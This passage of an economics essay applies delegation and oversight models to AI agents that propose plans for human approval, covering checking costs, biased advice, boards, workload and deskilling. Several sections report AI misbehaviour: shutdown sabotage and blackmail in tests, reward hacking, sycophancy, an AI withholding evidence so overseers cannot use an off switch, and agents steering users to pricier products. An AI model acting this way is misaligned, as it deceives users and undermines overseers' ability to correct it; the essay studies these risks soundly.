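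In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to her employer. If she is bad at spotting the AI's errors, checking its work is pointless for her. If doing the task herself takes 2 units of effort, handing it over loses her 1.4 units in expected success but saves her 2, so she hands it over. Her employer loses 2.6 units and gets back only 0.6 from the effort she saves.

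A better AI can make this worse. A more efficient worker, who loses 1 unit by doing the task herself, still does it when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she loses only 0.7 units by handing the task over, so she switches, and her employer ends up 1 unit worse off than when she did the work. She has judged the AI's reliability correctly in both cases. Workers who are good at catching errors do check the AI's work, and their results improve. Huang and colleagues show that a very small difference in this ability can move a worker from one way of working to another, so checking may stop suddenly instead of declining gradually.

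Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts' labels on 17 of 38 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's help, in about a third less time. The AI alone matched them on 14. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI did harm, and they present the exercise only to illustrate how to estimate the model's parameters.

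AI advice can also change what information reaches the people above the approver. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026), a chief executive who can't solve a problem may ask the board for help, but asking makes her look less able and increases her risk of dismissal. An AI gives her a private and almost free alternative, so she asks less often and the board learns less. Ferreira and Li show that the shareholders' best response is a friendlier board that monitors her less, which leaves weak chief executives in place for longer. Adopting AI on the board as well only partly offsets the effect, unless the technology helps directors considerably more than it helps executives.

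### Whether an AI has interests of its own

The zero-effort derivation assumed that the AI's favourite option differs from the principal's, whereas Athey and colleagues assumed for most of their analysis that an informed AI identifies what is best for the principal. Aghion and Tirole's agent disagrees with his principal because he has private benefits, such as career advancement, but an AI has no career to advance. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI's objective so that it doesn't shirk. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that economists' vocabulary of delegation applies to AI agents, but treats the assumption of divergent interests as the part that is harder to transfer.

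Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, propose studying AI systems with the economics of contracts. They raise the same objection to their own proposal, that an AI and its designer seem to share a goal because the designer chose it. They reply that the AI's behaviour depends on the goal someone specified, which may not be the one that person intended. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

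The objection is a good reason to doubt that an AI has a private benefit b, but it doesn't show that α equals 1. Any system that ranks options has a top choice, and α depends only on what that choice is worth to the principal, whether or not the system gains anything when she accepts it. The figures of 0.627 and 0.600 depend on α, B and the principal's cost of checking, not on b or β.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider misspecified goals routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers can't foresee every situation, and some of what they value is too hard to measure or to turn into a reward. Rewarding only the measurable part can make the rest worse. The AI that recommended a second-best site had a misspecified goal, because its instructions gave too much weight to an early opening.

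A human employee fills many of these gaps without instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase because law and custom supply the missing term, but a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes knocks it over. An agent built on a current language model would probably avoid the vase too, so the difficult cases are now less obvious omissions.

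Training can also change a system's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. Hadfield and Koh describe a language model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, may make an AI agent reluctant to challenge a request. If a finance chief hints that she likes one site, such an agent could rank it first even though another would earn more.

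A divergence can also come from the company that supplies the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that outside vendors often constrain how public bodies delegate to AI, which weakens those bodies' control over the terms. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for personal AI agents that recommend more expensive products to users they infer to be wealthy, even when those users have asked them not to. The paper treats an agent purely as a relation between inputs and outputs, without assuming it has intentions.

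*Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) formally models a small divergence of this kind. The AI privately knows how reliable it will be on a task. It has no selfish aim and values doing the work well, but it ignores what the user would gain by keeping control. Suppose the user gets 1 from doing the task herself and 2 from having the AI do it perfectly. She wants to hand it over only if she expects the AI's errors to reduce that benefit by less than 1, but the AI offers to continue as long as it expects them to reduce it by less than 2. If the expected reduction is 1.5, the AI accepts the task and the user can expect only 0.5, when she would have got 1 by doing it herself.

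Researchers disagree about whether language models have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which models behaved much as rational choice theory predicts, but also cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who dispute whether models' preferences are stable. If an AI's ranking of options shifts with the wording of a request, α is still meaningful as an average, but the principal can infer less about the agent's next recommendation from its past ones.

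The principal can at least try to raise α. Aghion and Tirole suggest that recruitment, training and rules can bring an agent's aims closer to hers, and she can rewrite an AI's instructions much faster than she can retrain a manager. Testing may also be easier. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, summarise a model by Chen and colleagues in which the principal can test an AI many times and the AI remembers earlier tests imperfectly. A misaligned AI either eventually makes a mistake that reveals its aims or behaves well to avoid detection, and with enough tests the principal does as well as if she had known those aims. Fudenberg and Liang consider the harder case in which she can't find out whether the AI is trying to help or hurt her, and ask how she should restrict its information and discretion to limit the damage.

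### Control rights and the incentive to share information

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI "weakly strategic" if its stated objective differs from what people value, so it may do well by its own measure at their expense. A "strongly strategic" AI could also rewrite its objective, alter its hardware or manipulate people to protect its original goal. In 2018, they considered their discussion of strongly strategic systems speculative. By 2025, Hadfield and Koh could cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

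The person in charge of an AI usually holds strong control rights. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that a designer may be able to cut off an agent's access to tools, transactions and communication channels even when the agent knows more than the designer. An AI agent can't simply ignore such a restriction the way Frederick the Great's officials ignored his decrees, but the designer still has to know when to impose one.

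Drawing on Aghion and Tirole, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI's predictions of human intervention should depend on what it believes people know as well as on how often they have intervened before. Earlier models of human control generally used only the frequency of past interventions. Someone who has an off switch but can't tell when to press it is unlikely to interfere, so a strongly strategic AI would have a reason to withhold the information that people need to use their authority. Designers therefore have to produce enough information for meaningful oversight while limiting how far the AI's behaviour depends on what people know.

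Aghion and Tirole's model gives a condition for this incentive. They consider an agent with early information that would make the principal's investigation easier. If she keeps the right to decide, he gains by sharing it only when β is greater than e, because her becoming informed is worth βb to him but he loses the chance e of getting his own favourite. In the worked example, the human agent has a β of 0.6 and, with a busy principal, an e of 0.513, so he shares what he knows because he is ignorant often enough to benefit from her help.

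With e equal to 1, the condition fails for any β below 1, so an agent that always knows its favourite option loses by making its work easier to check. Suppose b = 1 and β = 0.6 as before, and the AI could halve the principal's cost coefficient from 3 to 1.5 by laying out its evidence more clearly. Her checking probability would double to 0.267 and her payoff would rise from 0.627 to 0.653, but the AI's payoff would fall from 0.947 to 0.893.

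This derivation, unlike the earlier one, depends on b and β, so it applies only to an AI that behaves as if it loses something when the principal overrules it. A developer could create such a loss by accident, for example by training an AI on how often people approve its proposals. That AI would have an incentive to write plans that are easy to accept, even if they are hard to check. Without such a loss, an AI would have no reason to hide its evidence, though it might not volunteer it either.

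Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input might reveal how well aligned it is, since a poorly aligned system loses more when humans intervene. They warn against just counting the requests, because a strategic system could consult people often on matters where it already agrees with them and act alone on the others.

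## What the person who approves is told

An AI agent often chooses which options the approver sees, which facts accompany them and how to describe them in the summary, so it can control a decision without hiding evidence or making a false statement. Suppose the finance chief's agent picked its five sites from forty candidates. If the best of the forty was not among the five, she could investigate all five thoroughly and never consider it. Her checking probability then measures only her chance of finding the best site on the agent's list.

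Companies have good reasons to let AI systems make this selection. Park notes that they can sort incoming cases, propose alternatives that would otherwise take a lot of searching to find, and condense long documents. This reduces what a manager has to look at, so anything the system leaves out is unlikely to affect her decision.

A summary can shift decisions even if the reader knows exactly how the agent writes it. Suppose a quarter of the projects that an agent reviews would earn the company $1 million each, and the rest would lose $1 million each. The agent labels every project "promising" or "weak", and the finance chief has no other information. If the agent labeled only the good projects "promising", she would approve a quarter of them all, and the company would earn an average of $250,000 per project reviewed.

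Now suppose the agent's instructions lead it to label a third of the bad projects promising as well. Half of the projects it labels promising are then good, so approving them is no worse than refusing them. If she approves them, twice as many projects go ahead and the company earns nothing on average, even though she has misunderstood nothing.

Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT that the sender must commit to a rule in advance. A human adviser who wanted every project to go ahead would be tempted to call them all promising, and the finance chief would stop paying attention. Software that applies the same instructions to thousands of projects comes closer to such a commitment. The AI needs no aims of its own, since the rule may come from the vendor or from a division manager who set the agent up.

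### Whether an agent gains by helping the principal check

A subordinate gains from making the principal's own investigation easier only if β exceeds e. If E rises slightly, he is more likely to get βb, the value to him of the principal's preferred option, and less likely to get eb, the expected value of pursuing his own while she is uninformed. His net gain per unit of E is therefore (β − e)b. His effort also changes, but this barely affects his payoff because he had already chosen the level that suited him best.

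Aghion and Tirole compare this agent with one who holds the right to decide. The second agent's gain per unit of E is (1 − e)βb, which is never negative. He follows the principal's suggestion only when he has learned nothing himself, so her knowledge can help him but can't make him lose his favourite project. Delegation may therefore bring her more information if their interests are far apart. It can bring her less if their interests are close and sharing takes effort, because an agent who can already do what he wants may not bother to share.

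The busy principal in the worked example has a cost coefficient of 3. The gain per unit of E is then 0.087 for a human subordinate and 0.231 for a human with the right to decide. For an AI that always knows its favourite option and has aims of its own, the gain is −0.4 as a subordinate and 0 with the right to decide. Giving this AI the final decision would therefore remove its motive for withholding help but give it no reason to share anything. If the AI has no aims of its own, the principal can instruct it to set out its evidence.

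### Interpreting biased advice or handing over the choice

A principal who can't check the facts can still try to correct for her adviser's bias if she knows its direction. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased adviser can credibly tell someone who then makes her own decision.

Suppose the company has chosen a site and the finance chief must set the size of the plant. The best size for the company, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest plant she could build. The agent knows x but prefers a plant of size x + δ, where δ is its bias. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the actual size and its preferred size. The finance chief knows δ but can't verify anything the agent tells her.

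An exact report would not be credible. If she built whatever size the agent reported, it would report x + δ, and if she subtracted δ, it would add more. At δ = 0.1, the agent can credibly tell her only whether x is below or above 0.3. She builds a plant of 0.15 if the agent reports "below" and 0.65 if it reports "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. When x is exactly 0.3, the agent wants a plant of 0.4, which is equally far from both sizes. At any other value of x, it prefers the size that follows from a true report.

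Each range must be 4δ wider than the one below it, so a larger bias allows fewer ranges. Once δ reaches 0.25, the agent can't credibly tell her anything.

The principal's expected loss from this advice at δ = 0.1 is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. If she lets the agent choose the size, every plant is too large by δ and she loses δ², or 0.010. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) makes this comparison and also considers a principal who lets the agent choose any size up to 1 − δ. The table gives her expected loss in each case.

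| Bias (δ) | She acts on the most informative advice | The agent decides | The agent decides, up to a limit of 1 − δ | She decides uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |

At δ = 0.1, she loses three times as much by interpreting the advice as by handing over the choice. Delegation makes every plant slightly too large, but it uses everything the agent knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by communicating with him, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

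At δ = 0.3, she should ignore the agent and build a plant of 0.5. Her average loss is then 0.083, compared with 0.090 if the agent decides. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289. If the bias is between 0.25 and 0.289, she should let the agent decide, even though its advice would be worthless to her. Limiting the agent's choice gives a smaller loss than any alternative in the table, but she needs to know δ to set the limit correctly.

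Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This differs from the earlier result that a principal with a fully informed AI should keep the right to decide, because an uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model cannot improve on a proposal. All the other projects look alike to her. In the plant-size example, she can always build something a little smaller than the agent proposes, and an agent that expects this has a reason to be vague.

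An AI may not respond in that way. If it reports its favourite size, x + δ, without allowing for her reaction, she can subtract δ and lose nothing. Even a rough estimate of the bias would help. Her loss is the square of the error in her estimate, so correcting the report is better than accepting it unless she gets the direction of the bias wrong or estimates it at more than twice its true size. But an AI whose training reward depended on the size people finally built could learn to inflate its reports to offset the cut it expected.

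One AI product may also advise many approvers, some of whom correct for its bias while others accept its figures. Ottaviani studies an adviser who can't tell the two groups apart. If half of the approvers correct the advice and δ is 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser overstates every size by 0.2. Those who correct the advice learn x exactly and lose nothing. Those who accept it lose 0.040, four times what they would lose if everybody accepted it, because the adviser exaggerates more to offset the corrections.

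Ferreira and Li summarise a model by Huang and Ouyang (2025) in which AI advisers are unbiased, unlike human ones, but have difficulty capturing soft information. A company that replaced a human adviser with such an AI might remove a bias but lose some knowledge.

Many approvers can only accept or reject a proposal, not change it. *Accept or Reject* finds that, in this case, an uninformed principal who follows informative advice gets the same outcome as if she had delegated the decision. The agent recommends some bad projects along with enough good ones to make acceptance worthwhile, and a more biased agent gets more bad projects through. A finance chief who is considering a single site and has no information of her own therefore does no better or worse by keeping the right to refuse than by delegating.

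The person who approves may get more useful advice if the agent compares options for her. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The buyer can't rely on the seller's word that either good is worth buying, but the seller has no reason to misreport which one is better. An honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and also benefits the buyer. An AI trained on how often people approve its proposals would be in a similar position to the seller. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, since even a slight preference for one good could determine what the seller reports.

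The principal may also gain if the agent knows less. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that communication is better for her than delegation, the reverse of Dessein's ranking, if she can limit the precision of the agent's information. Suppose the agent, with δ = 0.1, can learn only which quarter of the range contains x. An honest report leads to a plant that is, on average, 0.1 smaller than the agent wants, while naming the next quarter up would make it 0.15 too large. The agent therefore reports honestly, and the principal's expected loss is 0.25²/12, or about 0.005, half of what she would lose by delegating to a fully informed agent. An agent that knew x exactly could shade its report slightly, so she could not trust precise advice.

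### What a vendor's training rules out

These calculations assume that the principal knows the size and direction of the bias. A company that rents an AI model from a vendor may know neither, because the vendor has adjusted the model through alignment training. This training steers the model towards aims such as safety and honesty. Park calls the range of recommendations that a system can realistically produce after this training its "behavioural feasible set". The company can change its instructions to the model and its staff can rephrase their questions, but these changes cannot undo the training.

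Park tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one from before this later training and one from after. Each model faced 20 business decisions, each with two options. In one, tests at a food producer show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or halt production and find the source. Park calls halting the "alignment-consistent" option, meaning the one in line with vendors' usual aims.

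Each model answered every question 50 times with no added context, then 50 more times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, an imminent financial crisis and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the alignment-consistent option chose it less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Decisions where it first favoured the alignment-consistent option | Reversals under pressure |
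|---|---|---|
| Llama before the later training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama after the later training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The later training made Llama favour the alignment-consistent option almost everywhere and made that preference much harder to shift. The vendor also mattered. On decisions about third-party welfare, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's preference in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%. Pressure never reversed either model's preference on physical safety or honesty.

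Park explains the pattern with a limit on how far a model's answers can move from their default. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how much two probability distributions differ. A model that picks an option 90% of the time has to move by at least 0.51 units to reach an even split. At 99% it has to move by at least 1.61, so a strong default can be very hard to reverse. The trained Llama fits this account. Some kind of pressure reversed its default in two of the four decisions that needed the smallest shift, and in none of the nine that needed a shift of more than 1.

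In a second experiment, the two Llama models ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. The earlier version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. For the trained version, the figures were 28% and 42%. A manager who asked for a ranking could not have known from the answer that training had changed whose interests came first.

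The experiments support the claim that training narrows what a model recommends, but they don't show that the narrowing harms companies. A human adviser who still wanted to halt production after hearing about shareholder returns might be giving good advice. The untrained Llama's reversals also overstate its flexibility, because a small shift was enough to count as a reversal. In the decisions where it initially favoured the alignment-consistent option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average.

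Park argues that better prompting can't solve the problem, but the tests are too limited to show this. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple and did not, for example, give a model a detailed company policy to apply. All four models were small or low-cost, and newer systems have since overtaken them. The questions also supplied both options, so the study measured which one a model would endorse, not which options it would have presented to a manager.

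### When the chief executive has a private adviser

In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive risks dismissal if she asks the board for help with a deal she can't assess, but she can consult an AI in private. The model determines how friendly the board must be for her to keep asking it for help.

Let s be the chance that the board solves her problem and k the chance that the AI does. Let w be her bonus for success, J the value to her of keeping her job and m the chance that the board is independent enough to dismiss her. She expects sw + (1 − m)J if she asks the board and kw + J if she asks only the AI, so she asks the board only if

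m ≤ (s − k)w/J

Suppose, for illustration, that the board can solve 60% of the problems the chief executive cannot. If the value of one solved problem is 1, her job is worth 0.03 to her, and avoiding the effort of finding a deal is worth 0.0125. Without AI, the shareholders do best with a bonus of 0.025 and a board that would dismiss a weak chief executive half the time.

If she has an AI that can solve 20% of the problems that defeat her, then at the same bonus she will ask the board only if her risk of dismissal is no more than 33%. A lower risk of dismissal also means that she needs less pay to make the job worth her effort, so the bonus falls to 0.021. But a smaller bonus gives her less reason to seek the board's help, so the dismissal rate has to fall further, to 28%. Expected profit falls by about 0.3%, a much smaller change than the one in monitoring.

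If shareholders left the board as it was, the CEO would stop asking it for help and use the AI instead. Shareholders therefore choose a friendlier board, and she keeps asking. The AI's availability weakens the board's oversight even though she doesn't use it as a substitute for the board's help. Monitoring also falls if the AI makes her better at solving problems herself, but the company then gains overall because she is more productive.

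If the board also adopts AI and gains the same 20 points in success rate as the chief executive, going from 60% to 80%, the dismissal rate recovers only to 42%, not 50%, because her bonus is still lower than before. *AI in the Boardroom*, the European Corporate Governance Institute's summary of the research, says directors are unlikely to gain more from AI than chief executives do, since most independent directors work part-time while chief executives use AI daily.

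AI that helps directors discover problems makes no difference in the model. Shareholders have chosen a board friendly enough for the chief executive to report her problems voluntarily, so directors learn nothing new from the AI. The AI would help if directors could use it to prove that she had withheld information and penalise her for it, but Ferreira and Li assume that contracts can't cover this.

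No one has yet tested the model against data from real boards, and it relies on the assumption that asking for help is a sign of weakness. It also assumes that shareholders can neither observe nor prevent the chief executive's use of AI, which may not hold if she works on a company system that records her questions.

Chen and Han (2026), whose model Ferreira and Li summarise, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion. Their chief executive is biased, and AI gives her more detailed and precise hard information, so she has more scope to make decisions that suit her own interests. Companies can limit the damage by changing her contract, but only at a cost, so adopting AI may reduce both profits and welfare. The harm in this model comes from the executive's additional knowledge, whereas in Ferreira and Li's it comes from what the board might not hear.

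## Why checking becomes costly: workload, urgency and lost skill

A company can keep all its approval rules and still lose control of its decisions if checking becomes harder for its approvers. They may have more proposals to review, less time for each one, or less skill than before. In Aghion and Tirole's model, any of these changes lowers the checking probability E, while formal authority stays where it was.

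### Workload

Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a principal with m identical subordinates, each working on a separate project. Her cost of checking depends on the total attention she pays to all of them, so time spent on one project makes it more costly to check the others. The effort conditions become:

Principal: (1 − αe)B = gP′(mE)

Agent: (1 − E)b = gA′(e)

The only change is that mE replaces E in the principal's cost function. Checking a project benefits her as much as before, but each extra subordinate makes it harder. She therefore checks each project less, and the subordinates investigate more.

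The table applies these conditions to the worked example, with α = 0.6 and a cost coefficient of 1.5. It also shows results for AI agents that always know their favourite option (e = 1). Payoffs exclude wages and running costs.

| Number of agents | Human agents: E | Human agents: e | Human agents: principal's payoff per agent | AI agents: E | AI agents: principal's payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
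| 1 | 0.545 | 0.303 | 0.405 | 0.267 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.513 | 0.388 | 0.133 | 0.627 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.053 | 0.611 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.639 | 0.396 | 0.027 | 0.605 |

With ten human subordinates, the principal has about a 4% chance of being informed about any one project. She gives all ten together less attention than she gave one, because checking is less worthwhile when subordinates work harder.

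Aghion and Tirole call a company overloaded if one more employee would reduce its profit when everybody's effort stays the same. They find that a company of the best size is always overloaded. Suppose a principal with two subordinates can hire a third at a cost of 0.35. If nobody's effort changed, he would add 0.31 to her payoff before that cost, so she would lose 0.04. But a third subordinate also spreads her attention more thinly, which raises each subordinate's chance of becoming informed from 0.513 to 0.569. Her payoff before the hiring cost then rises by 0.39, so she gains 0.04.

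She would do even better if she could convince her two subordinates that she would spend her afternoons playing golf, which would encourage them without adding a salary. Aghion and Tirole point out that this promise isn't credible, because she would gain by breaking it and checking their work. Hiring a third subordinate solves this problem by making her too busy to interfere.

This benefit disappears if the agents need no encouragement. An AI agent stays at e = 1 however busy the principal is, so her overload only reduces her checking. In the table, the payoff per human agent recovers as their number grows beyond two, while the payoff per AI agent keeps falling. She therefore has no reason to add an AI agent that would lose money if the other agents' behaviour stayed the same.

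She may still add many AI agents, because each one brings her 0.6 even if she never checks it and may cost very little to run. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal would want an unlimited number of subordinates if they cost her nothing. But checking adds the same 0.053 to her total payoff whether she has one AI agent or a hundred. With a hundred, she would be informed about roughly one project in 375.

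This arrangement makes sense only if α really is 0.6. If it is −0.5 and she doesn't know it, she loses 0.15 with one AI agent and 4.65 with ten, about thirty times as much. Ten copies of one model working under the same instructions could easily share the same harmful preference, which is unlikely among ten human managers.

One advantage of AI agents for a busy principal is that they wouldn't lose their initiative if she checked their work closely. Aghion and Tirole mention that she might give all her attention to a few subordinates, who would then lose their initiative, and none to the rest. With AI agents, she can concentrate on the largest or least trustworthy proposals without this effect.

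Even a few agents can create a heavy workload, since each may ask for approval many times during one task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them. Between requests, the agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its tool use faster than anyone can review them. The user also has her own work to finish, and in the model every request is another project competing for her attention.

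### Urgency

An approver with only one proposal to consider may still have too little time to check it. Aghion and Tirole consider an opportunity that lasts T days, where the principal can begin investigating only after the agent has made a proposal. Her best project earns B a day from when she finds it until the opportunity ends, while the agent's proposal earns an average of αB a day once she approves it. She earns nothing until she chooses, so she has to decide how long to investigate before giving up and approving the proposal.

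A day's delay at the start costs her αB. It also gives her a chance, at a daily rate h, of finding the better project and earning an extra (1 − α)B on each remaining day. If she values future profits as much as present ones, she should approve immediately when

T ≤ α / [(1 − α)h]

With a discovery rate of 0.5 a day, the limit is 3 days at α = 0.6 and 18 days at α = 0.9. If she discounts future profits at a rate r, Aghion and Tirole's rule uses (1 − exp(−rT))/r instead of T. This is smaller, so she would also approve somewhat longer-lasting opportunities without checking.

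If the opportunity lasts longer than the limit, she investigates until a deadline. Aghion and Tirole assume that discovery becomes harder the longer she looks. The table uses an illustrative rate of 5/(10 + t) after t days, which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.25 after ten days.

| Days the opportunity lasts | α = 0.6: days before she signs | α = 0.6: chance she learns the payoffs first | α = 0.9: days before she signs | α = 0.9: chance she learns the payoffs first |
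|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 51% | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 88% | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 13.1 | 98% | 0.7 | 29% |
| 30 | 20.8 | over 99% | 4.3 | 83% |

Urgency and trust reinforce each other. A principal who puts α at 0.9 approves a proposal with an 18-day life immediately, even though ten days of investigation would almost certainly show her the best project. If her estimate is correct, she is right to do so, because the best project would earn only about 11% more per day and she would lose several days' profit while looking for it.

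When an AI agent writes a plan faster, the principal has more time to check it, unless she uses the time saved to decide earlier or take on more decisions. The agent's speed alone is therefore not a reason to sign quickly. Suppose an opportunity closes in ten days and α is 0.6. If a human analyst takes eight days to write the plan, the principal has two days left and should sign at once. If an AI agent writes it in an hour, she can spend up to five days checking it.

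Whoever controls the timing of a proposal also partly controls how closely the principal examines it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent might delay a proposal to make the principal less likely to overrule it. An agent who prefers the same option as the principal gains nothing from delay, which only postpones the start, so lateness could be a reason for suspicion. They do not work out this case formally. They also note that directors who first become involved when they receive the annual report usually have no choice but to rubber-stamp it.

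### Lost skill

An approver can recover from a busy month or a tight deadline, but lost skill may take much longer to rebuild. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where people watch an automatic system and take over if it fails. A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may make the process swing above and below the target, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

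Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, a finance chief who once wrote investment plans herself may recognise an implausible freight forecast, while a successor who has only approved the agent's plans may not.

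Skilled people also need to know what has been happening recently. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system must act on very little information. An approver who receives a finished plan is in a similar position, because she did not follow the choices that led to it.

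In Bainbridge's account, a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Nobody can follow all of the computer's calculations as they happen, so the operator can only judge whether the results are acceptable. Bainbridge asked how people can tell which decision to accept if their judgement was not good enough to make the decision themselves. She called this "an impossible task" and argued that, if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient.

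This argument is stronger for a chemical process than for an investment plan. Recognising a serious flaw in a plan can be much easier than writing a good plan, and the finance chief may have days to look for flaws. But she still needs enough skill to know where to look.

The model shows why she might let that skill decline. Suppose that years of signing an AI agent's plans raise her cost coefficient from 1.5 to 3. If α is 0.6, her payoff falls only from 0.653 to 0.627. If α is −0.5 without her knowing it, her payoff falls from −0.15 to −0.33, a loss more than six times as large. Her skill is worth most when she has misjudged the agent, so ordinary results give her little reason to maintain it.

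The legal scholar Thomas A. Smith accepts that it is often rational to follow advice that is reliably better than one's own judgement, but argues that doing so throughout a career may erode the abilities on which meaningful human control depends (abstract of *The Death of Judgment?*, in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026). Immanuel Kant blamed people's dependence on others' judgement on a lack of courage. Smith thinks this explanation does not fit, because each decision to defer was sound, and concludes that urging people to think for themselves will not help.

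Smith also points to institutions that require reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. This requirement reduces what an approver gains by acting on what she learns. The principal with one AI agent and a cost coefficient of 3 gains 0.4 from overruling the agent when she is informed, and she checks with probability 0.133. If having to justify the departure reduces that gain by 0.2, she checks half as often. If it reduces the gain by 0.4, she stops checking.

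Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval, so if tired approvers accept any plan that reads fluently, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful checking even rarer.

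They describe the loop as a possibility, in a paper that argues a position and reviews other people's research. Some of their evidence comes from users' accounts of their own declining attention, or from early findings about brain activity in people who write essays with AI. This evidence makes the concern plausible but doesn't show whether experienced approvers catch fewer errors.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the technology changes.

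### Evidence from colonoscopy

Colonoscopy provides more direct evidence. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 at each centre, while the doctors got used to the software.

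The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

In the second period, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. Both were below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before AI was introduced, though the difference between that earlier rate and the AI-assisted rate was not statistically significant after adjustment. Comparing only the two later rates would make AI appear to improve detection, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated its benefit for this reason.

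The study was observational, and workload was an important confounder. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), argued that the heavier workload might have contributed to the fall. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but had less attention to give each patient.

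Chance may also have played a part. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would be expected if those rates had been unusually high by chance. Male and female doctors' results show the same pattern, with the five women's rate falling from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

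Later publications did not find the same decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination units. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that the groups with and without AI were similar. The detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates continued to improve. However, doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over those three years, which may have hidden some loss of skill caused by the AI.

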